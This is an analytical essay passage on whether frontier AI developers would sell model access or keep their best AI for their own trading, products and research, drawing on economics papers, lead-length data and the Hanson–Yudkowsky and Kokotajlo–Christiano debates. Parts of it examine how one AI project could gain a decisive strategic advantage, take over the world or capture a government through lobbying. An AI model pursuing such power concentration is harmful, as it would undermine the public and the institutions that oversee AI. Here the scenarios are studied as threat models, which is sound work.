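Abramovitch expects developers to use their best models for trading and perhaps for drug development. He thinks competition erodes trading profits much more than the Cournot formula implies. In his view, the total value of a trading advantage is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it, so two firms would together earn 50% of what one would earn alone, and five would together earn 20%. The Cournot formula gives 89% and 56%.

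In Abramovitch's example, the price of bitcoin differs by 1% between two exchanges, on $100 million of trade a year. The gap is worth $1 million a year to a single trader, but perhaps only $500,000 to two traders combined. The example is persuasive for methods that lead every user to the same mispriced asset. Two trading firms could use a general AI model to find different opportunities, but they would probably also use it to read the same earnings reports, and then they might well make the same trades.

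Abramovitch, a former trader, puts the trading industry's net revenue at about $200 billion a year. He thinks the leading AI companies could each set up a trading business within a year and make $1 billion or more after expenses. A reader of his essay put Anthropic's annualised revenue at the time at $44 billion. An extra billion would be a poor reason to give up sales on that scale, even though revenue is not profit. Abramovitch suggests that developers might keep selling to the public, but offer only their second-best models or models without the skills that trading needs. His argument therefore supports keeping some abilities for a few unusually profitable uses. It does not apply to industries where several firms can use the same AI without destroying each other's profits.

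*Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information* (Cespa, 2006) compares trading on information in financial markets with selling it. It considers somebody who knows what a share will turn out to be worth. If there is only one round of trading, share prices reveal exactly as much when this person is an analyst who sells a deliberately imprecise version of the information to many traders as when they are an insider who trades on it alone.

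With two rounds, traders still have the information they bought in the first round when the second begins, so they will pay for more only if it makes the earlier information partly obsolete. The analyst therefore sells poorer information at first and better information later, and loses some control over how fast the secret gets out. The insider uses the information himself, so he doesn't have to compete with his own past sales. The comparison fits AI only in part. Cespa notes that nobody can rent out information, whereas a developer that sells access rents out its model and can withdraw that access. It cannot withdraw outputs the model has already produced, including any that customers have used for distillation.

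García and Sangiorgi (2011), in *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, find that sellers of market information do best by selling either a very imprecise version to as many traders as possible or the most precise version to a few. *Selling Information in Games with Externalities* (2025) finds that when buyers compete fiercely enough, the seller may do best to sell nothing. Abramovitch's suggestion of weaker models for the public resembles selling the imprecise version. If trading firms compete as fiercely as he thinks, developers might not sell them anything better than that.

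### Models of AI markets

Economists have begun to model foreclosure by AI companies, meaning that a developer refuses to supply firms it competes with in another market, or supplies them with something worse. In *The Inference Bottleneck*, Besanson (2026) models a single developer that sells access to app makers and also has an app of its own. The developer can make the other apps slower or less reliable by giving them poorer service. Some of their users then switch to the developer's app, but some app makers give up or move to another supplier, and the developer loses their fees. It gives the app makers poorer service than its own app if

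AI's share of an app's quality × profit margin on the developer's app × response of the developer's market share > access fees lost as app makers leave

A developer is more likely to favour its own app over those of the app makers it supplies when its app earns a high margin. It is less likely to do so when it charges a high price for access to its AI, because it then loses more money when an app maker leaves. If switching suppliers becomes expensive for app makers over time, the developer may treat them well at first and worsen the service once they depend on it.

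Besanson applies the model to four companies and concludes that Google and OpenAI have the strongest incentives to discriminate. He reports a gap of about 0.27, on a service quality scale from 0 to 1, between the service Google would give itself and the service it would give others. This figure does not seem to follow from his formula. With the values he lists for Google, including a margin of 0.40 and 20 equal competitors, the formula gives a gap of at most about 0.08, even if Google lost no fees. Besanson describes the figures as illustrative rather than estimated, and they should not count as evidence about any company.

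Besanson's reasoning about Anthropic is more useful because it depends less on the numbers. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses and from selling access, so it would lose more than it gained by worsening that access to help its consumer chatbot. It has a stronger incentive to do this in programming tools, because Claude Code competes with tools that other companies build on its models. As of April 2026, Besanson had found no public evidence that Anthropic favoured its own tool.

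A developer can also keep its best model from most customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave to about 12 partners. In Besanson's model, the developer's gain grows with how much better the restricted model is and with the share of customers who cannot use it. He says the gain lasts as long as the developer withholds the model, but this depends on his assumption that there is only one developer. A rival with an equally good model could end that gain by selling access. He also accepts that restricting a dangerous model can be good for society, so a restriction alone does not show that a developer is trying to hold back its competitors.

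*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines a merger between a developer and a company that builds products on its model. The product company gets better at adapting the model with experience, and a rival developer offers another model in the second of two periods. The merger removes the fee between the two companies, so they invest more in the product. But it also ties the product to the developer's own model, even if the rival's turns out to be cheaper to adapt. The merger raises the two companies' joint profit and benefits consumers when experience with one model makes a big difference, but it can make everyone worse off when experience matters little.

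The bookkeeping example leaves out a disadvantage of using the AI instead of selling it. When a better model appears, an independent bookkeeping firm can switch to it, but a developer's own bookkeeping service has to keep using the developer's model. That matters little to a developer that expects to stay ahead for years, but one with a six-month lead could lose it before its service had won many customers.

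*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) warned that the market for the best models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Training a model is expensive and running it is cheap, so the cost per use falls as use grows. Vipra and Korinek feared that the monopolist would extend its power into its customers' markets. But these costs also give the monopolist a reason to sell, because each extra customer helps pay for the training.

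### What earlier companies did

The investment firm Renaissance Technologies is probably the best example of a company that used its methods itself instead of selling them. Its Medallion fund, which trades on patterns that computers find in market data, stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and later returned the existing ones' money. The fund now invests mainly for the firm's employees. Renaissance sells outsiders shares in other funds, which have earned much less, so it does roughly what Abramovitch expects of AI developers.

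Arora and Fosfuri's rule explains this well, because a competitor with the same methods would make the same trades and take a large part of the profit. But Renaissance also limits the size of Medallion, since very large trades move prices against the trader and reduce its advantage. A developer that traded with its AI would reach a similar limit, and could then earn more by selling the rest of its compute to customers in other industries.

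Amazon and Google sold what they had first developed for themselves. Amazon began selling online storage and computing in 2006, drawing on its experience of running its own shop. Netflix became a major customer even though Amazon has a competing video service. Google at first used its AI chips (TPUs) only in its own data centres. It began renting them to cloud customers in 2018, and in 2025 Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's, agreed to use up to a million of them.

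In both cases, refusing to sell would have done little harm to the competitor, which could have bought computing elsewhere, and the seller would have lost its fees. Google's parent company had also invested in Anthropic, as Vipra and Korinek note, so it shares in any profit that Anthropic makes with the chips. By contrast, refusing to sell an AI that no other company could match would leave the customer with something much worse.

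Chemical companies have licensed technology to direct competitors for decades. Union Carbide licensed its process for making common plastics so freely that critics said it had reduced profits for the whole industry. According to Arora and Fosfuri, Union Carbide was competing for licensees with other companies that had similar processes. Each company could gain by selling one more licence, although together they would have earned more if none had sold any.

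The large American airlines did something in between with the computer systems that travel agents used to book flights. They developed these systems and let other airlines appear in them. Rey and Tirole report that, before regulators intervened in 1984, smaller airlines were thought to pay high prices to be listed and to get poor positions on the agents' screens, especially if they competed directly with the system's owner. A developer that sells access to its AI and also has its own products could treat customer firms the same way without ever refusing to sell to them.

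In 1995 the American telephone company AT&T decided to separate from its equipment business. Regional telephone companies bought much of their equipment from AT&T and were about to compete with it in telephone services. They had reason to fear that the equipment business would favour AT&T, and might have turned to other manufacturers. Rey and Tirole show that a supplier can earn more by giving up its own business in the buyers' market if it would otherwise lose enough of those buyers. Nokia took the milder step of putting the phone software it sold to other manufacturers in a division kept separate from its own phone business. An AI developer could face the same problem well before it replaced anyone, because customers that expect it to enter their market can start looking for another supplier at once.

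## Would rivals with similar AI force the developer to sell?

Customers that distrust a developer can leave only if somebody else sells AI that is about as good. Premise 3 assumes that nobody else will have such AI for some time. If the premise is false, a developer that refuses to sell loses its customers to a rival, which seems a strong reason to sell. But the rival also lowers the price customers will pay, so the developer may earn little whether or not it sells.

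### A second supplier

In the bookkeeping example, the AI cut the cost of serving a shop from 60 to 10, and the developer earned the 50 saved by selling the AI or by entering the market. Now suppose a rival developer has an equally good AI. If the developer charges a fee of 50 for its AI, the rival can charge 45, the developer can cut its fee to 40, and each gains by undercutting the other until the fee is close to zero. The bookkeeping firm then pays little more than the cost of running the model and keeps almost the whole saving.

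Entering the market also stops being profitable. The firm can buy the rival's AI, so its cost is now 10, and it can lower its price almost to 10 and still make a profit. A developer that enters therefore earns nothing per shop, and loses money if entry costs anything. Its threat to enter, which could have brought in 90, is no longer credible. If both developers enter instead of selling, they push each other's prices down in the same way.

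A rival with slightly worse AI has a milder effect. If the rival's AI cuts the cost only to 20, the firm will pay 10 more for the developer's AI. A developer that enters must charge just under 20, so it also earns 10. Either way, it earns only its cost advantage over the next-best AI on offer. Entry costs therefore matter more when the developer's lead is small. If entry costs 20 per shop, a developer without a rival still makes 30 by entering, but one with this rival loses 10.

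Prices can stay high if the developers are short of compute. Suppose there are 100 shops, and two developers each have enough chips to serve only 40. Neither needs to undercut the other, because each can find 40 customers at a fee near 50. If a developer rents its chips from another company, that company may take this profit by raising the rent. Big Technology therefore expects the profits in AI to go mostly to the companies that make the best products and those that own the compute.

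### Would every developer hold back?

The developers could avoid a price war if none of them sold. Suppose it costs $10 million to start selling access, for infrastructure and staff to watch for misuse. A sole seller would take in $100 million. If several developers sell, the price falls to the cost of running the AI, and each loses its $10 million. Even without an agreement, they might all hold back if each expects the others to start selling as soon as it does.

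It is possible but unlikely that every developer would hold back. A developer that starts selling while the others hold back gains $90 million. Suppose five developers decide at the same time, without knowing each other's choices. If each has about a 44% chance of selling, selling and holding back earn the same on average, so nobody has a reason to change. The chance that all five hold back is then about 6%. Selling may be more tempting than this suggests, because a cheap, basic service might cost much less than $10 million to set up, and the first seller may keep its customers after others arrive, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

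Developers that already earn a lot from their own AI products have more to lose from a price war. But none of them could enter every industry at once, and a developer loses no sales of its own by supplying firms in an industry it has not entered.

Some rivals gain from cheap AI. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, a Japanese account of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, explains that Nvidia uses its models to sell more chips, and that Alibaba and Google use theirs to attract customers to their cloud services. These companies can profit even if they sell a model at cost. They can also publish it as an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Any company with enough chips can then run the model and sell access to it, which keeps the price low. The company that published the model cannot take it back.

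This source of competition could shrink. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies, most of which publish their best models, together earn about 10% as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. According to @IT, Meta has moved from open to closed models, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI has tightened its licence, and developers now wait longer before publishing a model's weights, increasingly for commercial reasons.

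### Long leads, short leads and ties

Some people think a developer with a long lead would sell its older models at a high markup and keep the newest to itself to get further ahead. They tend to doubt that five developers with similar AI would all refuse to sell.

Big Technology, by contrast, argues that a developer should sell its best models when its lead is long and perhaps keep them for its own products when its lead is narrow. If several developers are tied, it says, they should all sell products rather than access to their models, because access will bring in little. It says five to seven developers may now be near the top, with OpenAI and Anthropic narrowly ahead. It still considers them unlikely to withhold their best models, partly because doing so would destroy much of their revenue just as they prepare to sell shares to the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman,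 rejected the idea of withholding very capable AI, saying, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

The disagreement about long leads comes from what each side thinks the best model is for. Suppose the developer's newest AI cuts the cost of bookkeeping to 10 and its older one cuts it to 20. The fees it can charge depend on the best AI that rivals sell:

| Cost with the best rival AI | Highest fee for the older AI | Highest fee for the newest AI |
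|---|---|---|
| 40 (long lead) | 20 | 30 |
| 20 (short lead) | 0 | 10 |
| 10 (tie) | 0 | 0 |

Withholding the newest AI from sale costs the developer 10 per shop, whether its lead is long or short. A developer with a long lead can afford this because it still earns 20 from the older AI. It should withhold the newest AI if that AI is worth more than 10 per shop in some other use, such as research that extends the lead. Big Technology covers only products, and if research is left out, a developer with a long lead has little reason to give up the extra 10.

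Big Technology's advice about narrow leads also has a weakness. With a six-month lead, the developer in the original example earns 25 per shop whether it sells or enters, but it has to pay to enter. Entering is better only if shops stay with its service after rivals catch up and offer lower prices.

A third view is that rivalry will leave developers with hardly any profit. Once AI does most AI research, every developer's AI will search for better software using similar chips and data, and the resulting models will perform about equally well. AI companies, like water companies, could then provide something everyone needs without making much profit. A developer could escape this if no rival ever caught up, if it earned back its investment during a monopoly of a few months, or if it used those months to gain lasting political influence. Gaining such influence would resemble a decisive strategic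 advantage, and it would not require a long lead.

This view is more plausible at the end of a period of rapid progress than in the middle. In Forethought's model, a rival one month behind on an accelerating path keeps falling further behind in quality. Developers also differ more than the view assumes. For example, Google designs its own chips, and a company with many users gets feedback that others lack. A developer could use its AI to make money itself before selling any access, but that income also disappears once rivals have AI of the same quality, as the bookkeeping example shows.

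### How long do leads last?

Epoch AI records which model has the highest score on its Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top place for 352 days from March 2023. Seventeen models then held it in succession up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each and never for more than 98 days. Epoch counts any model with a higher score as the new leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error, so some of these leads were in effect longer.

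Companies hold the lead for longer than their individual models do, because they often beat their own records. From September 2024 to June 2026, 7 of the 12 changes in Epoch AI's list of record holders were from one OpenAI model to another. Going by release dates, OpenAI led for 200 days, then 216, then 180, with Google leading for 16 and 23 days in between. Anthropic then took the lead from OpenAI.

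The scores can also make a lead look longer than it is. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored nearly six points higher than any other company's model on the list. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year, so six points correspond to about five months of progress. But Anthropic released a higher-scoring model 47 days later. It had presumably been working on that model for some time, and a comparison of released models leaves out that work.

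The leading models have stayed close since then. In late October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It also passed a newer Google model on a separate index by the testing company Artificial Analysis (PYMNTS, *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*). After OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the blogger thezvi found that Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index only at its most expensive setting, and that the top models were tied one setting lower (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

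Small differences between these scores mean little. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026) describes a change in how Epoch calculates the index, and GPT-6 Astra has scored 166 in one edition and 169 in another. The ranking also depends on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering. The argument begins with programming, so it may not apply to the company with the best overall score.

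### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models limit what a developer can charge for anything they can do equally well, even if they never lead. Epoch AI estimates that from January to May 2026 the best of them were on average four months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. For this estimate, Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up if the data leave a reasonable chance that it is better. If it has to score higher outright, the gap is six months. Both figures may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that are not public.

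The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyberattack tasks in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In the autumn, Epoch's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so the gap may not have grown. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the most recent figures, from 3 December. Raschka counts how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached, and finds Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

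AISI's tests also show how quickly the price of a given ability can fall. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, came out four months after Claude Opus 4.6 and did about as well on the whole set of tasks. On the tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On the same basis, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later, cost $0.28. These are advertised prices, and some of the difference may come from cheaper ways of running models rather than smaller markups.

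Some customers do switch to rivals. @IT reports that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in July 2026. OpenRouter probably attracts customers who care about price and want to switch easily, so the share elsewhere may be much lower.

None of the three views fits this evidence completely. A developer can sell older models at a high markup only if they are still better than its rivals' newest models, and in late 2026 they were not. If Anthropic had withheld Claude Opus 5.5 in October, its best model on sale would have been Fable 5.1, which was three points behind OpenAI's best and level with Google's. The prediction that profits will vanish also looks premature, since OpenAI and Anthropic still earn far more than companies that give similar models away a few months later. Customers apparently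 pay a lot to get the best model a few months early. Big Technology's description of a narrow lead fits best, but the evidence on leads does not show whether customers would stay with a developer's products once rivals caught up.

### Can selling access shorten the lead?

Selling access exposes a model to distillation. A rival sends the model many questions and tasks, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The rival needs a fairly capable model to start with, but it pays only for the answers and its own training, not for the experiments, failed and successful, that went into the original. The rival can't learn from the answers how to build the next model, so distillation is better for catching up than for overtaking.

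In the bookkeeping example, suppose the developer would have a one-year lead if it sold no access, and entry costs 20 per shop. Entering the market then earns it 30. Selling access earns 50 over a full year, but only 25 if distillation cuts the lead to six months. Selling is better if the developer keeps a lead of more than about seven months. The figure for entering assumes that rivals can learn very little from the developer's own service. That is reasonable for bookkeeping, because a finished set of accounts reveals much less than unrestricted access to the model. A service that lets customers ask the model anything would reveal almost as much as selling access.

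A developer can forbid distillation in its terms of service, close suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning. @IT reports that developers accuse distillers of breaking these terms rather than of infringing copyright, because it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies had distilled American models without permission, and hinted at bans and sanctions. Kimi K3 scored slightly higher on Epoch's index than the best model of five months earlier. It is unclear how much distillation contributed to that score, because a company with good researchers and enough chips can also make progress without it.

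A developer could limit the damage by selling only older models, since rivals could not then distil its newest one. This gives a developer with a long lead another reason to keep its best model to itself. If its lead were short, holding back the newest model would still protect that model, but rivals could match anything the developer sold.

### Leads that nobody outside can see

All these measures cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch AI points out that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons. If the argument is right and a developer kept its best model to itself, that developer would appear to be falling behind in the rankings.

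In spring 2026, Anthropic was probably ahead of OpenAI in at least cybersecurity, although Epoch's public list of record holders has OpenAI at the top from December 2025 until June. The list does not include Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April. Mantell and Stewart report that Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 162.

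A hidden lead is hard to keep for long, because released models keep improving. At the recent pace, if a developer withheld a model for a year without improving it, the model would have to start about 14 points ahead of all others just to match the best of them at the end of the year.

The developer cannot see its rivals' unreleased models. Suppose it believes it is six months ahead and holds back its best model, but a rival releases an equally good one after two months. The developer has then lost two months of sales at a high price, and its own products have had only a two-month head start.

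## Would a developer that kept its AI to itself be outgrown by those that trade?

Lost sales also slow the developer's growth. It needs chips, electricity and other companies' software to improve its AI, and customers' fees help to pay for them. A developer that stops selling might have the best AI today and still fall behind, because developers that sell can buy more of these inputs. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated a general form of this problem in 2008, before anyone had a very capable AI.

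### Hanson's case for trade

Years before the debate, Hanson had already argued in *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson, 1999) that people who think about the future expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency. Small tribes once made nearly everything they needed, but people today are rich because each place specialises and buys the rest from elsewhere. One of his examples was a space colony, which would have to produce almost everything itself. A self-sufficient settlement in Antarctica would be easier to build, yet hardly anyone wants to build one.

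Another example was a small group that improves its technology so fast that it takes over the world. Hanson thought this could happen only if progress in the group's field depended on nothing outside that field, the group could keep making that progress, and progress in that one field was enough to dominate everyone else. He knew of no technology like this. Chips, for instance, get harder to design with each generation, and they keep improving because a richer world can spend more on designing them.

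In a November 2008 post, collected in his book with Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The gap tends to be large if quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller if it depends on many minor ones. Leaks reduce the gap because competitors copy what works. Buying from other firms also reduces it, because the winner's suppliers then share in its success.

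Later that month, in "Total Tech Wars", Hanson warned that people can bring about a winner-take-all race by expecting one. If a company believes its rivals want total victory, it has a reason to stop trading with them, and they then have a reason to stop trading with it. He hoped companies would seek ordinary profits and let themselves depend on one another. A developer that plans to keep its AI to itself still has to buy from other companies, which might take its secrecy as a threat.

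In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives fifteen reasons to doubt that one small team's AI could outdo the rest of the world at innovation or theft within days or months. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduces the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. Several reasons support Hanson's case for trade: most economic progress does not come from basic research, most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and complex systems such as brains and cities depend more on many details than on their overall design. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites are weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed.

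One of the fifteen reasons is much less convincing now. Hanson wrote that the overall design of AI systems had mattered only modestly in 60 years of research. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. But Google's competitors then built their own models on it, which supports Hanson's wider claim that good ideas spread.

### Yudkowsky's reply

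Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems could trade what they had learned. He wrote in December 2008 that if two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of it, and neither can use the other's concept without a common language for sharing it. The problem is worse if the AIs have different designs. He pointed out that programmers at the time sometimes shared data but almost never transferred what one AI had learned to another. An AI could therefore use an improvement to its own code far more easily than it could sell it, and the benefits would build up in one place.

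He also thought that people would be left out even if AIs did trade with each other, since nobody can install an upgrade in a human brain. Economists usually answer such worries with the principle of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. Yudkowsky replied that this holds only if dealing with the other person takes little time and effort. An AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people would not spend what feels to it like a year explaining a task to someone who will probably get it wrong.

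In response to "Total Tech Wars", he distinguished three possibilities:

- Progress is smooth enough that nobody comes to dominate, even if nobody shares technology.
- Progress is steeper, so one competitor will dominate if nobody shares, but not if everyone does.
- Progress includes sudden jumps, so a competitor that has shared everything so far can make one more discovery and take over.

The outcome depends on people's expectations only if progress is steep but has no such jumps. Yudkowsky thought AI progress would have them, and if it does, a history of trade would not protect anyone.

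Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards. He thought AI systems were incompatible because researchers cared more about writing papers than about making systems that worked. He expected groups that shared standards to beat loners who started from scratch.

Hanson's prediction has done better on this point. A company can now download an open-weight model, which contains a great deal of learned knowledge, and train it further for its own purposes. Distillation can also pass some of a model's abilities to a model with a different design. But neither method reveals everything the original developer knows about training models, so that knowledge may still build up inside one company. Yudkowsky's prediction about sudden jumps has not been tested yet, because it concerns AI that can do AI research without people.

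### The exchange of 2019

Kokotajlo (2019) considered the question under assumptions more favourable to Hanson. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's expectation that AI would change the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster, with many companies and countries taking part. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that one AI project would be able to take over the world.

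He thought that, several times in the past 300 years, the most powerful country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 times faster, a three-year lead should give the same advantage, and if it becomes 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology.

He then used a simple model to explain how a project could get so far ahead without inventing more than everyone else combined. Suppose that 1,000 useful ideas are public, the leading project has 100 secret ideas, and each of nine rivals has 50. The leader can use 1,100 ideas and each rival 1,050, so the leader makes new discoveries slightly faster. If it keeps them secret, the gap grows. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

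Christiano objected that projects also use each other's secret ideas, by buying products that contain them. If the nine rivals trade, each can use all 450 of their secrets as well as the 1,000 public ideas, for a total of 1,450. A leader that does not trade has only 1,100.

Kokotajlo asked why the leader could not buy technology without selling its own. It could then use its own 100 secrets, its rivals' 450 and the 1,000 public ideas, more than anyone else. Christiano answered that buying takes money. A company lets others use its inventions in return for payment, which it spends on developing more. A project that refuses to sell has less to spend on chips and on other companies' technology, so in time it falls behind.

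Kokotajlo agreed that this would happen in the long run, but thought that investors or a parent company could pay for a few years of secrecy. He said that DeepMind, an AI company, was losing its parent company about $1 billion a year, and noted that armed forces routinely keep their technology secret. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that such rapid growth might draw 10% of the world's output into AI research, and that even Google might then be unable to keep up without sales. Kokotajlo accepted this, saying that investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor the next.

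He suggested that a government could solve this problem. If it taxed an economy growing quickly because of AI and gave the money to a secret project, the project's funding would grow with the economy. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he did not expect a company to do so. A company with more computing power than the rest of the world would already account for a large part of the world's spending.

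Christiano also questioned why a company with much better technology would need secrecy, when it could become dominant by selling products. Kokotajlo doubted that selling products would make the company dominant, because it would attract attention, and governments would tax or nationalise it or others would copy it.

They disagreed about alliances too. Kokotajlo thought rivals would struggle to combine against the leader, since they would have to hide their shared discoveries from it, and secrets known to many people tend to get out. Christiano thought the rivals needed no alliance, because ordinary trade would serve the same purpose.

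Wei Dai proposed a middle position in which a developer sells services without revealing how they work, as Google does with its search engine. Kokotajlo replied that any company able to do this obviously would. Selling access to a model largely fits this description. On this argument, a developer has little reason to stop selling unless the model's answers help its rivals a great deal, as they might through distillation.

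### What Kokotajlo changed his mind about

In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo wrote that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time, and that none of his critics had noticed the mistake.

Suppose everyone gains about 10 new ideas a year, mostly from published research, and the leader has 30 secret ones, so its rivals need three years to catch up. If progress becomes ten times faster, everyone gains 100 ideas a year, and rivals can match the leader's 30 secrets in less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secrets.

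Kokotajlo compares competing AI projects to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. If every project relies on its own discoveries, the cars stay three seconds apart, much as the lead in Forethought's model stayed at one month. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars, so the distance between them grows slightly but the gap in time shrinks.

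He still believed that a lead of between four months and three years would probably be enough to dominate, and that such leads were reasonably common. But he no longer thought the leader could easily keep a three-year lead while progress sped up, unless it did a large share of the research itself. He guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start might still succeed. It might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism, so it would not have to fight one.

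A reader asked whether the power to dominate might depend on how many secret ideas the leader has rather than how long rivals need to find them, and Kokotajlo said it might. In the example, the leader still has 30 ideas that nobody else has, and if those are enough to win a war, it hardly matters that rivals will have them in four months. But four months gives a company that hopes to profit from products little time to win customers.

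### How much would secrecy have to be worth?

Suppose two developers each start with 100 units of compute (the growth rates here are invented). One sells access to its AI, and its compute grows by 50% a year. The other keeps its AI to itself and relies on investors, and its compute grows by 30% a year. After three years, the seller has about 338 units and the other developer about 220. To get as much done, the developer that doesn't sell would need each unit to be about 1.54 times as productive as the seller's, so its productivity per unit would have to grow about 15% a year faster. After five years, each unit would have to be about twice as productive.

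Secrecy alone does not make compute more productive, since the seller can also use its best AI for its own research. Secrecy helps if the secretive developer learns from the seller's products while the seller learns nothing from it. An advantage of 15% a year from this one-way learning alone seems hard to sustain, because the secretive developer would mostly be learning things the seller already knew.

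But the seller cannot use all its compute for research. Suppose it needs 40% to run its AI for customers:

| Years from the start | Secretive developer, all for research | Seller, total | Seller, for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 1 | 130 | 150 | 90 |
| 2 | 169 | 225 | 135 |
| 3 | 220 | 338 | 203 |
| 4 | 286 | 506 | 304 |

The secretive developer now has more compute for research for about the first three and a half years. The seller needs roughly two more years to overtake it in total research. With these numbers, Kokotajlo is right that a few years of secrecy could benefit the developer, and Christiano is right about longer periods. The result depends heavily on how much compute customers use. If they needed only 10% of the seller's compute, the seller would overtake the secretive developer in about nine months.

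### Compute for customers or for research

If a developer can buy as many chips as it wants, selling its AI's labour does not have to take compute away from research. Suppose an hour on a chip costs $2 and customers pay $5 for the work the AI does in that hour. The developer can spend $2 to replace the hour it sold and $3 on another hour and a half. If all chips are already in use, the developer cannot buy a replacement straight away, so it loses an hour of research for every hour it sells. It gives up research now in return for more compute later, once more data centres are built.

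Anthropic faced a shortage of this kind in 2026. The company had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter, according to Clubic's *'It surprised us'* (2026).

Waiting is worth less if research speeds up later research, as in Forethought's accelerating example, because an hour of research this year may then be worth several next year. That favours keeping the compute. The developer's profit on each hour it sells also matters. If a rival forces the price down from $5 to $2, the developer earns only enough to replace the hour it sold, and trade no longer helps it grow. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest when chips are easy to buy and customers pay well above cost.

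### Who could afford to stop selling?

In 2026, the leading developers had far more revenue to lose than DeepMind had in 2019. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026). Axios reported in late September that OpenAI's was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources. The figures are unaudited, and they project recent sales over a full year rather than showing what either company earned in the past twelve months.

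Investors could replace some of this money. *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that OpenAI was trying to raise at least $30 billion. If Anthropic stopped selling, it would need more than two investments of that size every year to replace its revenue. But it would also save the cost of serving customers. If that cost were half its revenue, about one such investment a year would make up the difference, at least until its rivals had grown further. Investors would have to pay for research with no sales in sight, though, and they value these companies partly because their sales are growing so fast.

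A developer with another large business is in a better position. Google could pay for AI research out of its advertising revenue for some years without selling access to any model. But it would be competing with companies that spend on a similar scale. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies planned to increase their capital spending by 77% from $410 billion in 2025. The companies could change these plans, and some of the spending is on computing that they will rent to customers. If Google stopped selling AI and the others did not, they could use their AI revenue to spend more, while Google would have to take more from its other businesses.

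A government could afford to fund a secret AI the longest. The United States collects over $5 trillion a year in federal taxes, and matching the four companies' planned investment would take about a seventh of that. But a government that paid so much would expect to decide how the AI was used, and it might have little interest in helping the developer replace its competitors.

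## What would the developer have to control?

Premise 2 is that the developer can direct its AI to serve the developer's ends. That requires four kinds of control. The AI has to do what the developer wants, and outsiders must not obtain the model or the methods behind it. The people who run, staff and own the company have to go along with the plan, and governments have to allow it.

### The AI

An AI can fail its developer by making mistakes. Suppose it gets each step of a job right 99% of the time and nobody catches its errors. It would complete a 10-step job without an error about 90% of the time, but a 100-step project only 37% of the time. To complete 1,000 steps without an error 90% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time. A developer using the AI internally would need it for many long projects, such as building a product or training a successor, while customers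 often buy help with short ones.

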